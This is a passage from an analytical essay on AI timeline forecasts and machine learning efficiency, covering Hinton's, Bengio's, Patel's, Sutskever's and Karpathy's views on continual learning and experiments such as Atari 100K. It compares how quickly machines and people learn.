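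A lower loss also does not guarantee better performance at any particular task. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* that performance improves steadily with scale on some tasks but levels off or gets worse on others.

The second result of 2020 came in May, when Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) introduced GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. Until then, developers typically adapted a language model to a new task by training it further on thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. Brown and his colleagues contrasted this with people, who can usually do a new language task after a few examples or a simple instruction. They gave GPT-3 an instruction and usually 10 to 100 examples in its input, and left its parameters unchanged.

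GPT-3 correctly answered 64.3% of the general knowledge questions in TriviaQA with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with many. The last score matched or beat the best specially trained models that also couldn't look anything up. On CoQA, which tests reading comprehension through conversation, it scored 81.5, 84.0 and 85.0 under the same three conditions. It did badly on some other tests, including one on judging whether one sentence follows from another.

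The amount of data needed for a new task appeared to have fallen from thousands of examples to dozens, but the examples added only about 7 points on TriviaQA and 3.5 on CoQA, and GPT-3 could already do most of each task without them. Larger models generally gained more from examples than smaller ones across 42 benchmarks, which is stronger evidence of learning. Brown and his co-authors took this as a sign that larger models were "perhaps" better at learning to learn.

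### Hinton's change of mind

In October 2020, after GPT-3's release, Hinton predicted in MIT Technology Review's *AI pioneer Geoff Hinton* (2020) that deep learning would eventually "do everything", but only after "quite a few conceptual breakthroughs" and a massive increase in scale. He said GPT-3 was about a thousand times smaller than the brain. He also said neural networks were surprisingly good at learning from little data relative to their number of parameters, "but people are even better". In a 2021 speech quoted by Daily Times, he said that robots taking over was "a very long way off".

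Geoffrey Hinton gave the first dated forecast in a CBS interview in March 2023 (*CBS interview with Geoffrey Hinton published March 25th, 2023*). He said that "until quite recently" he had thought general-purpose AI was 20 to 50 years away, and that he now thought it might be 20 years or less (University of Toronto, *CBS News travels to Toronto to explore the future of AI*). That May he told the New York Times that he used to think AI smarter than people was "30 to 50 years or even longer away" (Popular Science, *'Godfather of AI' quits Google to talk openly about the dangers*).

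Within about six weeks, he recalled two different earlier forecasts. They were for slightly different events, which may explain part of the discrepancy, but people also tend to misremember what they used to believe. We can't calculate how far his date moved. He may have gone from 20 years to slightly under 20, which is barely a change, or from 50 years to 10.

His reasons also varied. He described a trend to the New York Times, suggesting that one take the difference between earlier and current systems and "propagate it forwards". In another interview that May, quoted by Fortune (2023), he said he had "suddenly switched" his views and that machines were now very close to human intelligence. Neither statement depends on how much data the machines needed.

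He made the argument about learning in October 2023, on a panel at the tenth-anniversary meeting of the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines (CBMM 2023). That spring, while thinking about low-energy computing, he had come to suspect that digital networks were a better form of intelligence than brains. Developers can make many copies of a network that behave identically, and a network can store more knowledge than a brain in far fewer connections. He said he had believed for 50 years that making AI more like the brain would make it work better, but no longer did.

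He then addressed the claim that brains learn from less data. In his view, earlier comparisons had set an MIT undergraduate against an untrained network. He said that when the undergraduate is compared with a large language model "on some new task", there is "not nearly so much difference in statistical efficiency". People learn quickly because they have a rich prior, a large stock of expectations about how things are likely to be, and he saw no reason why a machine couldn't have one too.

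People often take this to mean that a pre-trained model learns a new task about as fast as a person does. On the panel, he said only that the difference was much smaller, and it may still be large.

Storing facts efficiently is also different from learning them efficiently. A network might store more facts in each connection than a brain does and still need far more text to learn them. Hinton had noted in 2020 that people are in the opposite position, with a huge number of parameters compared with the amount of data they get.

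Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, agreed with much of what Hinton said on the panel, but his explanation of why language models succeeded suggests almost the opposite. Five years earlier, he said, researchers would have debated how machines could ever form abstract concepts without a body or a simulated world. Machines turned out to be able to learn from the internet, which he compared to the coal and oil that fuelled the Industrial Revolution. On this account, the models succeeded because they had so much data, which makes learning efficiently less necessary.

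### Bengio's change of mind

Bengio's revision is better documented because he wrote it down himself. In August 2023, he wrote in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* that he had moved his forecast for human-level AI from "decades to centuries" to 5 to 20 years "with 90% confidence". He gave the earlier range from memory, as Hinton did.

If the remaining 10% is split evenly between earlier and later dates, his median falls within the range. It is 10 years away if half that time is as likely as twice that time, and 12.5 years away if arrival is as likely a given number of years before the median as after it. That puts the median between 2033 and early 2036, more than a decade before the 2047 date for HLMI in that autumn's survey of AI researchers.

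Bengio changed his mind because of progress in what psychologists call system 2 abilities, or slow, deliberate reasoning. He and others had written papers arguing that neural networks lacked some ingredient for it. Then GPT-4 reasoned noticeably better than ChatGPT had, although its developers had probably changed nothing fundamental besides using more computing power and more or better data. Bengio had also spent over two years on a training method of his own that might provide the reasoning abilities still missing.

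An inefficient learner needs more computing power and more data, so his reasons don't support the idea that machines had begun to learn like people. Bengio agrees in his *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* that AI systems still lack fundamental pieces. He argues for worrying anyway because money is going into research and progress in language and intuitive understanding has been unexpectedly fast.

TIME reports that Hinton also forecast 5 to 20 years for AI that outperforms people at all tasks, and quotes Bengio as saying they reached their conclusions "without talking to each other". That makes their agreement somewhat more impressive, but the forecasts are still far from independent because both men were looking at the same few models. *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?*, a compilation of forecasts, describes Hinton as the less confident of the two.

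Not everyone who studied the question converged on those dates. In a 2023 discussion that the compilation also records, Kokotajlo's median for transformative AI was 2027, Cotra's was 2036 and the researcher Ege Erdil's was 2073.

Both men have since made less precise statements. In April 2025 Hinton put superintelligence 4 to 19 years away, with "a good chance" of 10 years or less, according to PPC Land. That range covers 2029 to 2044, one year later than his 2023 range of 5 to 20 years (2028 to 2043), although PPC Land presents it as a shorter timeline. The good chance of arrival by 2035 was new. In Business Today's *Human-Level AI In Just 5 Years?* (2026), Bengio describes possibilities ranging from AI doing most human tasks within five years to slower progress if the technology reaches some unseen limit.

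### LeCun and Marcus

LeCun, then the chief AI scientist at Meta, drew a different conclusion from the same models. His 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, starts by asking how machines could learn as efficiently as humans and animals, and argues that making language models larger would not be enough. Like Patel, he uses the example of a teenager learning to drive. He suggests that people learn this quickly because they already have a model of how the world behaves, acquired mostly by watching it. He proposes a new kind of network that would learn to predict abstract descriptions of what happens next.

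LeCun's position is close to Lake's, except that LeCun wanted machines to learn nearly all of the structure. Like Hinton, he explains fast learning by what the learner already knows, but the two disagree about whether text can supply that knowledge.

In October 2024, TechCrunch reported LeCun's view that getting such a system to work would take years, if not a decade. A decade would mean 2034, well within Bengio's range. LeCun therefore disagreed with Hinton and Bengio more about which machines would succeed than about when.

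Marcus came closest to a dated forecast in 2022. After Elon Musk predicted AGI by 2029, Marcus offered him a $100,000 bet against it, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI timelines*. The offer implies that Marcus thought AGI by 2029 was less likely than not, but we can't infer from it how far past 2029 his median date was.

Marcus's criticism had shifted in emphasis by the time Hinton appeared on the television programme *60 Minutes* in 2023. In *What was 60 Minutes thinking, in that interview with Geoff Hinton?*, Marcus objects that language models are mimics with a "loose grip on reality". This complaint concerns reliability and understanding, and a model could improve on both without learning from less data.

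The table compares the four. Blank cells mean that the statement included no date of that kind, and the last column classifies the reasons.

| Person | Date of statement | Event forecast | Earlier date | Later date | Stated reason | Learning efficiency or breadth? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | March 2023 | General-purpose AI | 20 to 50 years away | 20 years or less | Progress is faster than people think | Breadth |
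| Hinton | May 2023 | AI smarter than people | 30 to 50 years away, or longer | | Recent progress, projected forwards | Breadth |
| Hinton | October 2023 | | | | Pre-trained models learn new tasks from few examples | Learning efficiency |
| Bengio | August 2023 | Human-level AI | Decades to centuries away | 5 to 20 years | Better reasoning without a fundamentally new design | Breadth |
| LeCun | 2022 and October 2024 | Human-level AI | | Years, if not a decade | Machines need to learn a model of the world | Learning efficiency (no revision) |
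| Marcus | 2018 | | | | Deep learning needs too much data and transfers poorly | Learning efficiency (no revision) |
| Marcus | 2022 | AGI | | Not by 2029 | | |

The only statement that attributes a change of mind to learning efficiency gives no date, and both revisions that give a new range of dates are based on breadth of ability. Hinton's view of learning may well have influenced his dates, since he said he changed his mind about brains and digital networks in the same spring that he revised them. But he never said by how many years this changed his forecast.

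### Testing Hinton's argument

Hinton's comparison treats pre-training as the machine's equivalent of an undergraduate's earlier life. This is reasonable if we want to know how quickly each will learn the next task, because the undergraduate also uses what they already know. Lake and his co-authors had themselves listed learning-to-learn among the things that help people learn quickly.

It is a much less reasonable answer to whether the brain learns more efficiently overall. GPT-3's training text contained roughly 225 billion words, about 1,100 times as many as Patel thinks a person takes in by 18, and later models used far more. On Chollet's definition, that extra experience counts against the machine, even if it can give the machine a rich prior, as Hinton argued.

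In-context learning may not be the kind of learning that people do. *Report on the large language model meeting at Berkeley* (2023) records that everyone at the meeting "kept pointing out" that this learning doesn't update the model. A sceptic could say that the examples in the prompt merely bring out an ability the model already has.

*Solving a machine-learning mystery* (Zewe, 2023) describes MIT research on networks similar to large language models. The researchers found that such a network can hold a smaller, linear model inside its hidden layers and use a simple learning algorithm to train it on the examples in the input, while the outer network's parameters stay fixed. This shows that in-context learning can be real learning. But linear models are among the simplest models to train, and the result doesn't establish that a commercial chatbot does the same when someone explains an unfamiliar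 job to it.

The undergraduate also keeps what they learn, whereas GPT-3 kept nothing from its input, which could hold only about 1,500 words. Hinton acknowledged a related gap on the panel when he said that AI still needed "fast weights", a second set of connection strengths that change quickly in response to recent experience. The practical obstacle he described is that current hardware is efficient because it applies one set of weights to many inputs at once, which it couldn't do if each input had its own weights.

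The tasks in the comparison must also be new to the model. Brown and his co-authors wrote that their terms leave open whether GPT-3 learns a task from scratch or "simply recognizes patterns seen during training". They also searched the training data for copies of their test questions. The overlap made little difference for most data sets, and they marked or left out any result where it might have inflated the score.

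This check rules out memorised answers, but it doesn't show that the task was new. A model that has never seen a particular French sentence may have read millions of others. In that case, a few examples of translation show it which task to do but teach it almost no French. An undergraduate who had to learn French from those examples would have a far harder task.

The best evidence from GPT-3 on this point comes from tasks its developers designed to be unfamiliar, such as unscrambling words or using an invented word after seeing one definition. GPT-3 could do these to some extent, but they are small tasks, and even an invented word is used like the real nouns and verbs in the training text. Pietro Perona of Caltech, also on the 2023 panel, described a much harder task: designing an experiment and interpreting the results. He said no machine came close to even "a lousy biologist" at this, although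 his students' software could recognise about 100,000 species of plants and animals.

Hinton cited no experiment in which undergraduates and a model learned the same unfamiliar task. His argument removes an unfair comparison, but GPT-3's results support it only for short language tasks that resemble the training text, not for lasting learning or for work unlike anything the model has read.

He has since argued that models can also improve without much new data. In an interview reported by Fortune (2026), he describes a model that reasons from its beliefs to a conclusion that contradicts another of them. The contradiction then serves as a training signal, so models could become "hugely smarter without a lot more data". He expects AI to surpass the best mathematicians within a decade. The method should work best in mathematics, because a contradiction there proves that something is wrong and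 the model can look for the faulty step by reasoning. Outside mathematics, reasoning is often not enough. For example, a new employee with two conflicting beliefs about how an office works usually has to ask someone which is right.

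## Forecasts since 2025 that turn on how machines learn

In 2025 several prominent people began to make separate forecasts of when AI would learn on the job, or to name its inability to do so as a main obstacle to the other advances they expected. Their dates ranged from 2026 to 2045. From December 2025, AI agents (language models that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision) became much more useful. Many forecasters then moved their AGI dates earlier, though there was little sign that the models had become better learners.

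### An even bet on 2032

In June 2025, Patel (2025) gave even odds that by 2028 an AI would be able to do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including emailing people to chase missing receipts. He gave the same odds that by 2032 an AI would be able to learn on the job as easily and quickly as a person, in any white-collar work. For example, after six months, an AI video editor should understand his preferences and his audience as well as a human editor would.

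Few forecasts address continual learning so directly. This one specifies the kind of work and a human standard, and its example adds a time limit. It doesn't limit what the model may have read before its first day, though a human editor also arrives with decades of experience. The hardest requirement to meet is probably "any", because a single office job that the AI learned slowly would delay the event.

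Patel had spent over a hundred hours building tools for his podcast out of language models, and he rated their work five out of ten. It bothered him more that they never improved. A model would start making good suggestions after he had rewritten a few of its paragraphs, but the improvement disappeared when the session ended. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written notes.

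He based his date on a rough comparison with past progress, not a calculation. He saw no obvious way to fit continual learning into current models, but seven years seemed to him long enough for someone to find one, because the first GPT model had come out only about seven years earlier.

He also expected the yearly chance of AGI to drop sharply after 2030, when companies can no longer quadruple their training computation every year. Spreading a 50% chance of learning on the job evenly from June 2025 to the end of 2032 puts about 37 percentage points before 2031. If the drop after 2030 applies to learning on the job too, even more of that chance would fall before 2031.

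Kokotajlo replied that he agreed with most of this. He also gave 2028 for a milestone roughly like the tax one, but he put a 50% chance on human-like learning on the job by the end of 2028, four years before Patel's date. He argued that once AI automates coding and then research, ideas that would otherwise come in 2032 will come within months. They seem to agree on how hard the problem is and to disagree on how fast research will go when machines do most of it.

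Greenblatt, who also replied, doubts that people learn in a fundamentally different way from models. He thinks people learn at work mostly by noticing when something went well or badly and adjusting, which is roughly what reinforcement learning does. Models are worse than people at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt, but he considers both differences of degree and sees progress on both.

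Greenblatt expected AI to automate AI research before it matched the best human sample efficiency, and he supported this with a calculation. A human lifetime takes perhaps 3 × 10^23 operations, and companies would soon use 10^27 for a single training run, over 3,000 times as many. A machine that learned as efficiently as a person, and needed no more computing than a brain to do so, would therefore become vastly superhuman almost at once. But he allowed that a machine might need more computing per experience than a brain does to learn efficiently, which would make the jump slower.

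Researchers at Anthropic were more optimistic about continual learning. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in August 2025 that it had some evidence that the problem was "not as difficult as it seems". His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. That is the earliest date forecast here, but the prediction is hard to score because a developer might be satisfied with a model that keeps good notes, an approach Patel had already tried and found inadequate.

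### Sutskever's 5 to 20 years

Ilya Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and now runs the research company Safe Superintelligence. In an interview dated 25 November 2025 (*Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, 2025), Patel asked him when there would be a system that could learn as well as a human and become superhuman as a result. Sutskever answered "5 to 20" years, which means 2030 to 2045 (transcript published by Patel as *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*). He didn't say how confident he was in that range, so his answer doesn't give a median.

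Sutskever's forecast is entirely about learning. He points out that people would not meet a definition of AGI that required already knowing how to do every job. He imagines a superintelligence more like a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little but could learn to be a programmer or a doctor.

He thinks current models generalise "dramatically worse than people", and he illustrates this by comparing two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career. He says the models resemble the first student but are more extreme, because developers collect every existing competition problem and then generate more.

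Sutskever also answers the objection that evolution did people's pre-training. He accepts it for sight and movement, which people's ancestors needed for hundreds of millions of years. But he argues that those ancestors didn't write software, so if people still learn to program quickly and reliably, they probably "have just better machine learning, period". This is a good argument that innate skill isn't the full explanation, though programming does draw on older abilities. Chollet's list of inborn knowledge includes small numbers and basic geometry, some of which may help with mathematics.

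Sutskever discusses one possible ingredient, the value function, a running estimate of how well things are going. In the simplest reinforcement learning, a model may take thousands of steps before anyone grades the result, and learns nothing until then. A teenage driver knows immediately that a turn went badly. A good value function would give the model a similar signal partway through, but Sutskever thinks it would only speed up learning that is already possible. He has ideas about the deeper principle but won't describe them, because companies no longer discuss such things openly.

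That secrecy makes his forecast hard to examine. He also has a commercial interest in the diagnosis, since his company sets itself apart by its different technical approach. His forecast could hold even if current methods keep improving. The Decoder (2025) reports that three days after the interview he clarified that scaling would continue to bring improvements, but that "something important" would still be missing.

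### Karpathy's decade and Sutton's missing three quarters

Andrej Karpathy helped lead OpenAI in its early years and later directed AI at Tesla. In October 2025 he told Patel, in *AGI is still a decade away*, that agents would take about ten years to work properly. By an agent he meant something like an employee or an intern. Willison (2025), a programmer, had just accepted 2025 as "the year of agents". He noticed that he and Karpathy defined the word differently, so they could both be right.

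Karpathy gave a lack of continual learning as one reason for his ten-year forecast, along with too little intelligence and poor use of computers. When Patel asked why ten years, he said he had spent about 15 years watching people make predictions, and that after averaging it all out "it just feels like a decade". We therefore can't derive a separate date for continual learning from his forecast. Fortune (2025) reports that he called his timelines five to ten times more pessimistic than many public ones, though he still regarded ten years as optimistic for AGI.

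Karpathy does not think machines have to learn the way animals do. He calls pre-training a "crappy evolution", a practical way to give a network some built-in ability before it learns anything in particular. He thinks pre-training both fills the network with facts and develops the circuits that let it learn in context. He suspects that the facts make models worse at unfamiliar problems, and would like researchers to remove many of them, leaving a "cognitive core".

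Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, wants AI to start by learning from experience instead. In Patel's summary of his position, an animal has to make sense of the world without labels or a library, and an AI should do the same. Karpathy replies, much as Zador argued, that evolution supplies a lot of what looks like learning in animals.

Weeks before Karpathy's interview, Sutton had called language models a "dead end", a remark that Fortune quotes from a podcast host. His more recent position sounds milder. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* presents Oak Lab, a company he co-founded with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that learn continuously. In it, Sutton credits language models with roughly a quarter of intelligence and calls catastrophic forgetting (the overwriting of old knowledge by new) "totally curable" with one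 of their algorithms. We can't derive a date from either remark, and the remaining three quarters might take two years or fifty.

### Less than one chance in a thousand

The most pessimistic forecast is Bouchard's, which gives AGI a chance of well under 0.1% by 2032. It appeared in the same month as Karpathy's interview. Patel's forecast about learning has the same deadline but gives a 50% chance. Bouchard's definition of AGI requires machines to match people in more than data efficiency, but that can hardly explain a 500-fold difference in probability.

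Bouchard argues that language models will not become AGI and that AGI will need a new approach. Models learned language from an enormous supply of text, and no comparable supply exists for tasks such as operating a computer. Learning purely by trial and error, without such data, has worked for Go but not, in Bouchard's view, for games with many more possible actions, like *StarCraft*. Bouchard also cites Chollet's account of companies paying large workforces to write training examples that fix particular failures, which makes a model look more intelligent without making it better at learning.

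Bouchard thinks seven years would be too short to turn the new approach into AGI, even if researchers found it tomorrow. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that language models were the subject of a paper or two in 2018, and that an accurate description of what they would do by 2025 would have sounded absurd then. He added that researchers now have far more computing power and better software. Bouchard answered that seven years of work on language models had not produced AGI, and another commenter, titotal, added that much of the new software is built for current methods.

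Byrnes's example makes Bouchard's 0.1% estimate look too low, though it doesn't show that AGI is likely by 2032. Bouchard claims a little over 95% confidence in the estimate. If the remaining 5% is the chance that Bouchard is wrong, the chance of AGI by 2032 must average less than 2% in those cases, because 5% of 2% is already 0.1%. It could easily be higher if Bouchard has misjudged how quickly new methods develop.

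| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Douglas | Continual learning solved "in a satisfying way" | 2026 |
| Kokotajlo | Human-like learning on the job | 50% by the end of 2028 |
| Patel | Human-like learning in any white-collar job | 50% by 2032 |
| Sutskever | A system that learns as well as a person | 2030 to 2045 |
| Karpathy | Agents that work like employees | About 2035 |
| Bouchard | AGI, with human data efficiency required | Under 0.1% by 2032 |

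### What changed after December 2025

Two months after the interview, Karpathy wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer and compared the new coding agents to a "powerful alien tool". In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026), a podcast host for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, calls this a complete reversal. He thinks the main cause was the release of Claude Opus 4.5.

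Karpathy changed his mind about coding agents. Sequoia Capital's *AI Ascent 2026* (2026) lists him among the guests at its 20 April conference. In his interview with the firm, which Dubach quotes in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, he told people to look again at agents "as of December", because they had started to work. He also let an agent adjust the training of a small language model overnight, and it found improvements he had missed in months of tuning by hand. By October 2026, according to Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents*, he was writing that AI could finish in weeks what would once have taken leading experts years.

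All of this is compatible with Karpathy's ten-year forecast. He had already called coding agents extremely impressive in October 2025, when he was using them every day. He said an agent that could replace an employee would take ten years, and that lasting memory was one of the things agents still lacked. The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research* reports that he still doesn't expect gains in coding to carry over smoothly to work that is harder to measure. In the October post he added that most professionals were seeing only a modest benefit. He has revised his view of what models can do with their existing skills, but that isn't evidence that he expects them to learn new ones sooner.

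Wiblin makes the same distinction about the field as a whole. In his July 2026 review he found "literally no progress" on continual learning or the other supposed obstacles, yet agents had suddenly become useful. He thinks this happened because more data and computing made models less likely to fail at any one step. This is plausible, because an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a chain of 100 steps in 37% of attempts, and at 99.9% it will succeed in 90% of them. A model can therefore become reliable enough to be useful without learning more efficiently.

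He moved his own AGI dates about a year earlier, and he thought this was typical of people who follow the subject closely. In January, fully automated AI research in 2027 would have shocked him, and only 2029 or 2030 seemed plausible. By July he could imagine it in 2027 and found 2028 plausible. His reasons included AI companies' revenue and reports that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. He still thought the process could take until the mid-2030s, and he listed poor sample efficiency among the unresolved questions.

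One of Wiblin's cautions about METR's time horizon concerns learning on the job. METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes people who are new to the code. Wiblin suggests that an employee who knew the code well might sometimes need only a tenth of the time, so a task of 12 to 24 hours would take one or two. If horizons keep doubling every four months, models will make up that factor of ten in about 13 months. Models can overtake experienced employees in this way even if they learn slowly, provided that the work resembles what they were trained on.

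The same can't be said of messier work. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, put one in charge of a café in Stockholm. The agent hired two baristas and handled the bureaucracy, but it sometimes missed the deadline for ordering food, and in two months the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000. Wiblin counts this kind of failure as the main evidence for later dates. It is weaker evidence about learning in particular, because the agent may have been bad at planning from the start, and new cafés run by people often lose money too.

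### More data, or better learning?

In June 2026 Patel argued in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that progress had come mostly from more and better data, and that it was unclear whether models had become much more sample-efficient. This would explain why Wiblin saw agents improve so much without any progress on continual learning.

Patel describes even reinforcement learning as another way of producing data, because the model trains on its own successful attempts much as it trained on internet text. This works only if the model already succeeds sometimes, which is why, he says, developers also need so many expert-written examples.

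As indirect evidence, Patel cites Epoch AI's finding that openly available models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. Competitors can copy data by questioning a rival's model through its public interface, but they can't copy its training tricks that way. Patel argues that catching up would take longer if the tricks were what mattered. The inference is reasonable but not very strong, because tricks also spread through published papers and researchers who change jobs. Developers have also learned to get much more from the same amount of computing, as the estimates of algorithmic progress showed, even if they have done little to reduce the data needed.

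### Whether anyone needs an efficient learner

Patel does not conclude that AI progress must stop, because developers can spread the cost of inefficient training over many uses. Suppose teaching a model one office skill costs $100 million, far more than any school would spend on a student. If people then use the skill a billion times, the training costs ten cents per use.

The calculation is different for knowledge that only one employer needs. Nobody will spend even $1 million teaching a model what a single podcast's audience likes, and no one could have collected the examples in advance. Patel expects many jobs to include such problems, and he would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than in mid-2026. Sutton's "big world hypothesis" is a more general version of this idea. If the world is far more complex than any model or simulator, a model's approximations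 will always need updating, however long it trained.

One way around this is to put the local knowledge in the model's input. Patel and Karpathy discussed why models seem to learn so much better from their input than from training. Patel calculated that the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 holds about 0.07 bits in its parameters for each token of training text, but stores about 320 kilobytes of temporary data for each token of input, some 35 million times as much. Karpathy compared the parameters to a hazy memory of something read a year ago and the input to working memory.

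These figures measure storage, most of which can't be new information, because a token from a vocabulary of about 128,000 conveys at most 17 bits. Keeping everything would also take too much space. A person who works 2,000 hours a year and takes in 2,000 words an hour would take in about 5 million tokens a year, or 1.7 terabytes of temporary data at Llama 3's rate. Newer designs store less, but products still summarize long sessions. Patel had seen a coding agent undo a hard-won improvement because the summary left out the reason for it. Greenblatt nevertheless thinks building on in-context learning may be the best route to continual learning.

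A second way around the problem is the AI companies' plan to have automated researchers solve it. In June 2026 Patel left open whether this could succeed. By November he expected superintelligence by 2030. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, an episode from Patel (2026), he said he had given his reasons in an essay on AI that improves itself. He still maintained in the episode that models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less productive. He seems to have moved towards the view that Kokotajlo put to him in 2025. If a superintelligence must be able to learn a job as well as a person can, his forecast for when machines will do so has also moved, from 2032 to 2030 or earlier. It moved because he expects faster research, while his opinion of how well current models learn has hardly changed.

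Everyone in this dispute accepts that current models learn inefficiently. They disagree about how much valuable work developers can prepare a model for in advance, and above all about whether that work includes AI research. Developers can probably prepare a model for much of AI research. Karpathy's agent, for example, improved a training setup with a score that a computer could check, so the agent could try one change after another and keep what worked. Finding a new principle of learning may be different, because a researcher has to decide which idea is worth testing before there is any score to check.

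Wiblin reviews some evidence Anthropic has published on that kind of judgement. In cases the company selected because its researchers thought they had gone in the wrong direction, its model Mythos proposed a better one 64% of the time. Where the researchers thought they had chosen well, it did so only 20% of the time. AI systems judged the proposals, though they had information on how each project turned out. These figures suggest that the model could help the people who choose what to try but not yet replace them.

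Automated researchers might also run short of computing power for experiments. Wiblin notes that Anthropic's research team has grown from tens of people to thousands without radically speeding up progress. Sutskever thinks that testing a new idea takes much less computing power than building the best product. He recalls that AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier, ran on two graphics chips, and that no experiment in the paper introducing the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used more than 64. Patel objected that the transformer became standard only after people had tested it at larger and larger scales. If Sutskever is right, many automated researchers could explore many learning methods at once, which would make Kokotajlo's forecast of 2028 easier to believe, but they would spend most of their time waiting for chips if each promising idea needed an enormous training run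 to test it.

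## Experiments comparing how fast machines and people learn

Researchers have measured how fast machines learn for years, though nobody can yet test whether automated researchers will invent better ways to learn. Some of these experiments closely resemble the survey milestones, but only one of those below arguably meets a milestone exactly as AI Impacts worded it. Results are closest to the milestones for simple, unfamiliar games, where the best system of 2026 needs fewer moves than a typical person, and furthest from them for Go.

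| Milestone | Closest experiment | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes | About two hours of play on each of 26 games | Not shown. The practice is about six times too long, though the human opponent is stronger than a novice |
| Match a novice at a random game within ten minutes | ARC-AGI-3 | Shown for simple turn-based games, but not for computer games in general |
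| Beat the best Go players with a human's number of games | Programs that played over four million games against themselves | Not met, by a factor of more than 80 |
| Recognise an object seen once | Matching handwritten characters | Not shown for objects in real scenes |
| Group objects from unseen classes | Sorting photographs from 50 unfamiliar classes | Arguably met, since the question sets no pass mark |
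| Translate a new language from one bilingual document | Translating Kalamang with a grammar book | Not shown. The best models approach one human learner, but the milestone requires a team of experts |

Because the surveys ask only about feasibility, a milestone that no experiment has shown may still have been reached.

### Two hours of Atari

The standard test of fast learning in video games is Atari 100K, which covers 26 games. A system gets 100,000 actions in each game and holds each action for four frames, for a total of 400,000 frames, as *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) explains. At 60 frames a second, that is 1 hour and 51 minutes of play. The system's neural network normally starts with random connection strengths and learns each game separately from the picture and the score.

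The human scores used for comparison come from a professional games tester. The tester practised each game for about two hours, then played around 20 rounds of up to five minutes each, with the sound off (quoted in Grace 2020, *Atari early*). Papers often call the results "average human performance", although they come from a single professional. They aren't expert scores either, since Grace easily found higher ones online for several games.

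Researchers convert raw scores to a common scale with the formula (agent − random) / (human − random), where "random" is the score from pressing buttons at random and "human" is a human tester's score. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists the reference values. In *Breakout*, random play scores 1.7 and the tester scored 30.5, so an agent that scores 88.1 gets 300%. In *Private Eye*, the tester scored 69,571, so an agent that scores 1,000 gets about 1%. The mean of those two results is 151%, although the agent has barely started to learn one of the games. A very high score in one game inflates the median across games less than the mean.

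EfficientZero, which Weirui Ye and colleagues introduced in 2021, was the first well-known agent to pass the human level on both mean and median score. Its mean was almost twice the tester's score, and its median was slightly above it. It learns to predict what each action will lead to and uses those predictions to search through possible moves before it acts, which lets it learn more from each minute of real play.

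In 2023 Max Schwarzer and colleagues came close to this level with BBF (Bigger, Better, Faster), an agent that does not look ahead. BBF uses a larger network than earlier agents of its kind and trains repeatedly on stored experience. It also periodically resets part of the network, because a network trained for too long on a small amount of data begins to memorise it.

According to *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers*, a successor, EfficientZero V2, held the best result by July 2025. Agents that learn a model of the game but don't search ahead were well behind. The best of those compared in *DyMoDreamer* (2025) had a mean of 156.6% and a median of 71.3%, so it fell short of the tester in at least half of the games. One of those games was *Freeway*, in which the player guides a chicken across a road and scores only on reaching the other side. A person knows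 what to try as soon as they see the road, but an agent that presses buttons at random will almost never get across in two hours, so it has no success to learn from.

*Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox, 2026) improved BBF by training five networks together and averaging their estimates of how much reward each action will bring. With little data, these estimates are noisy, so an agent that always picks the action with the highest estimate will often pick one whose reward it has overestimated. Averaging cancels some of the noise. The five-network agent had an interquartile mean score (the average of the middle half of all results) of 0.96, where 1 is the tester's level, compared with 0.84 for BBF under the same settings.

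A single network of roughly the same total size as the five scored only 0.72. As in the experiments on data-limited pre-training, several networks made better use of scarce data than a larger one trained in the ordinary way. But the five networks took about eight times as much computing time as BBF and beat it in only 15 of the 26 games. Feigenbaum and colleagues compared their agent only with versions of BBF, trained on a reduced schedule to save computing, so their result doesn't show that it was the best agent of 2026.

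These agents and the tester had about the same amount of practice at each game, so the comparison is unusually even. It is arguably biased against the agents, because the tester had a lifetime of seeing objects move and the agents started with no experience. Under Chollet's definition, this difference counts in the agents' favour. There is therefore a good case that the best agents reached human learning efficiency over two hours in these games.

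This claim does not extend far beyond the 26 games tested. The organisers chose games that need neither advanced exploration nor memory, leaving out games like *Montezuma's Revenge*. An agent that has learned one game must also start again for the next, while the human tester gets better at learning games.

### Twenty minutes instead of two hours

The survey milestone allows 20 minutes of experience, or 18,000 of the 100,000 actions. None of the results above was measured at that point. The DyMoDreamer agent was saved every 2,500 steps, so a version with about 20 minutes of experience could have been tested, but the comparison uses only the final version.

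Scores after two hours don't show who was ahead after 20 minutes. A person might understand a game within five minutes and improve little after that, while an agent might press buttons almost at random for the first half hour and still reach the same score by the end.

The milestone is easier in another respect, because the opponent is a novice rather than a professional tester with two hours of practice. An agent that reaches 40% of the tester's level after 20 minutes might still beat a novice. Without novices' scores on the same games, we can't say whether the weaker opponent makes up for the shorter practice. "Half of all Atari games" also covers far more than the 26 games in the benchmark. Grace notes that there are hundreds of Atari games, though she thinks respondents probably had in mind the 57 that researchers normally use.

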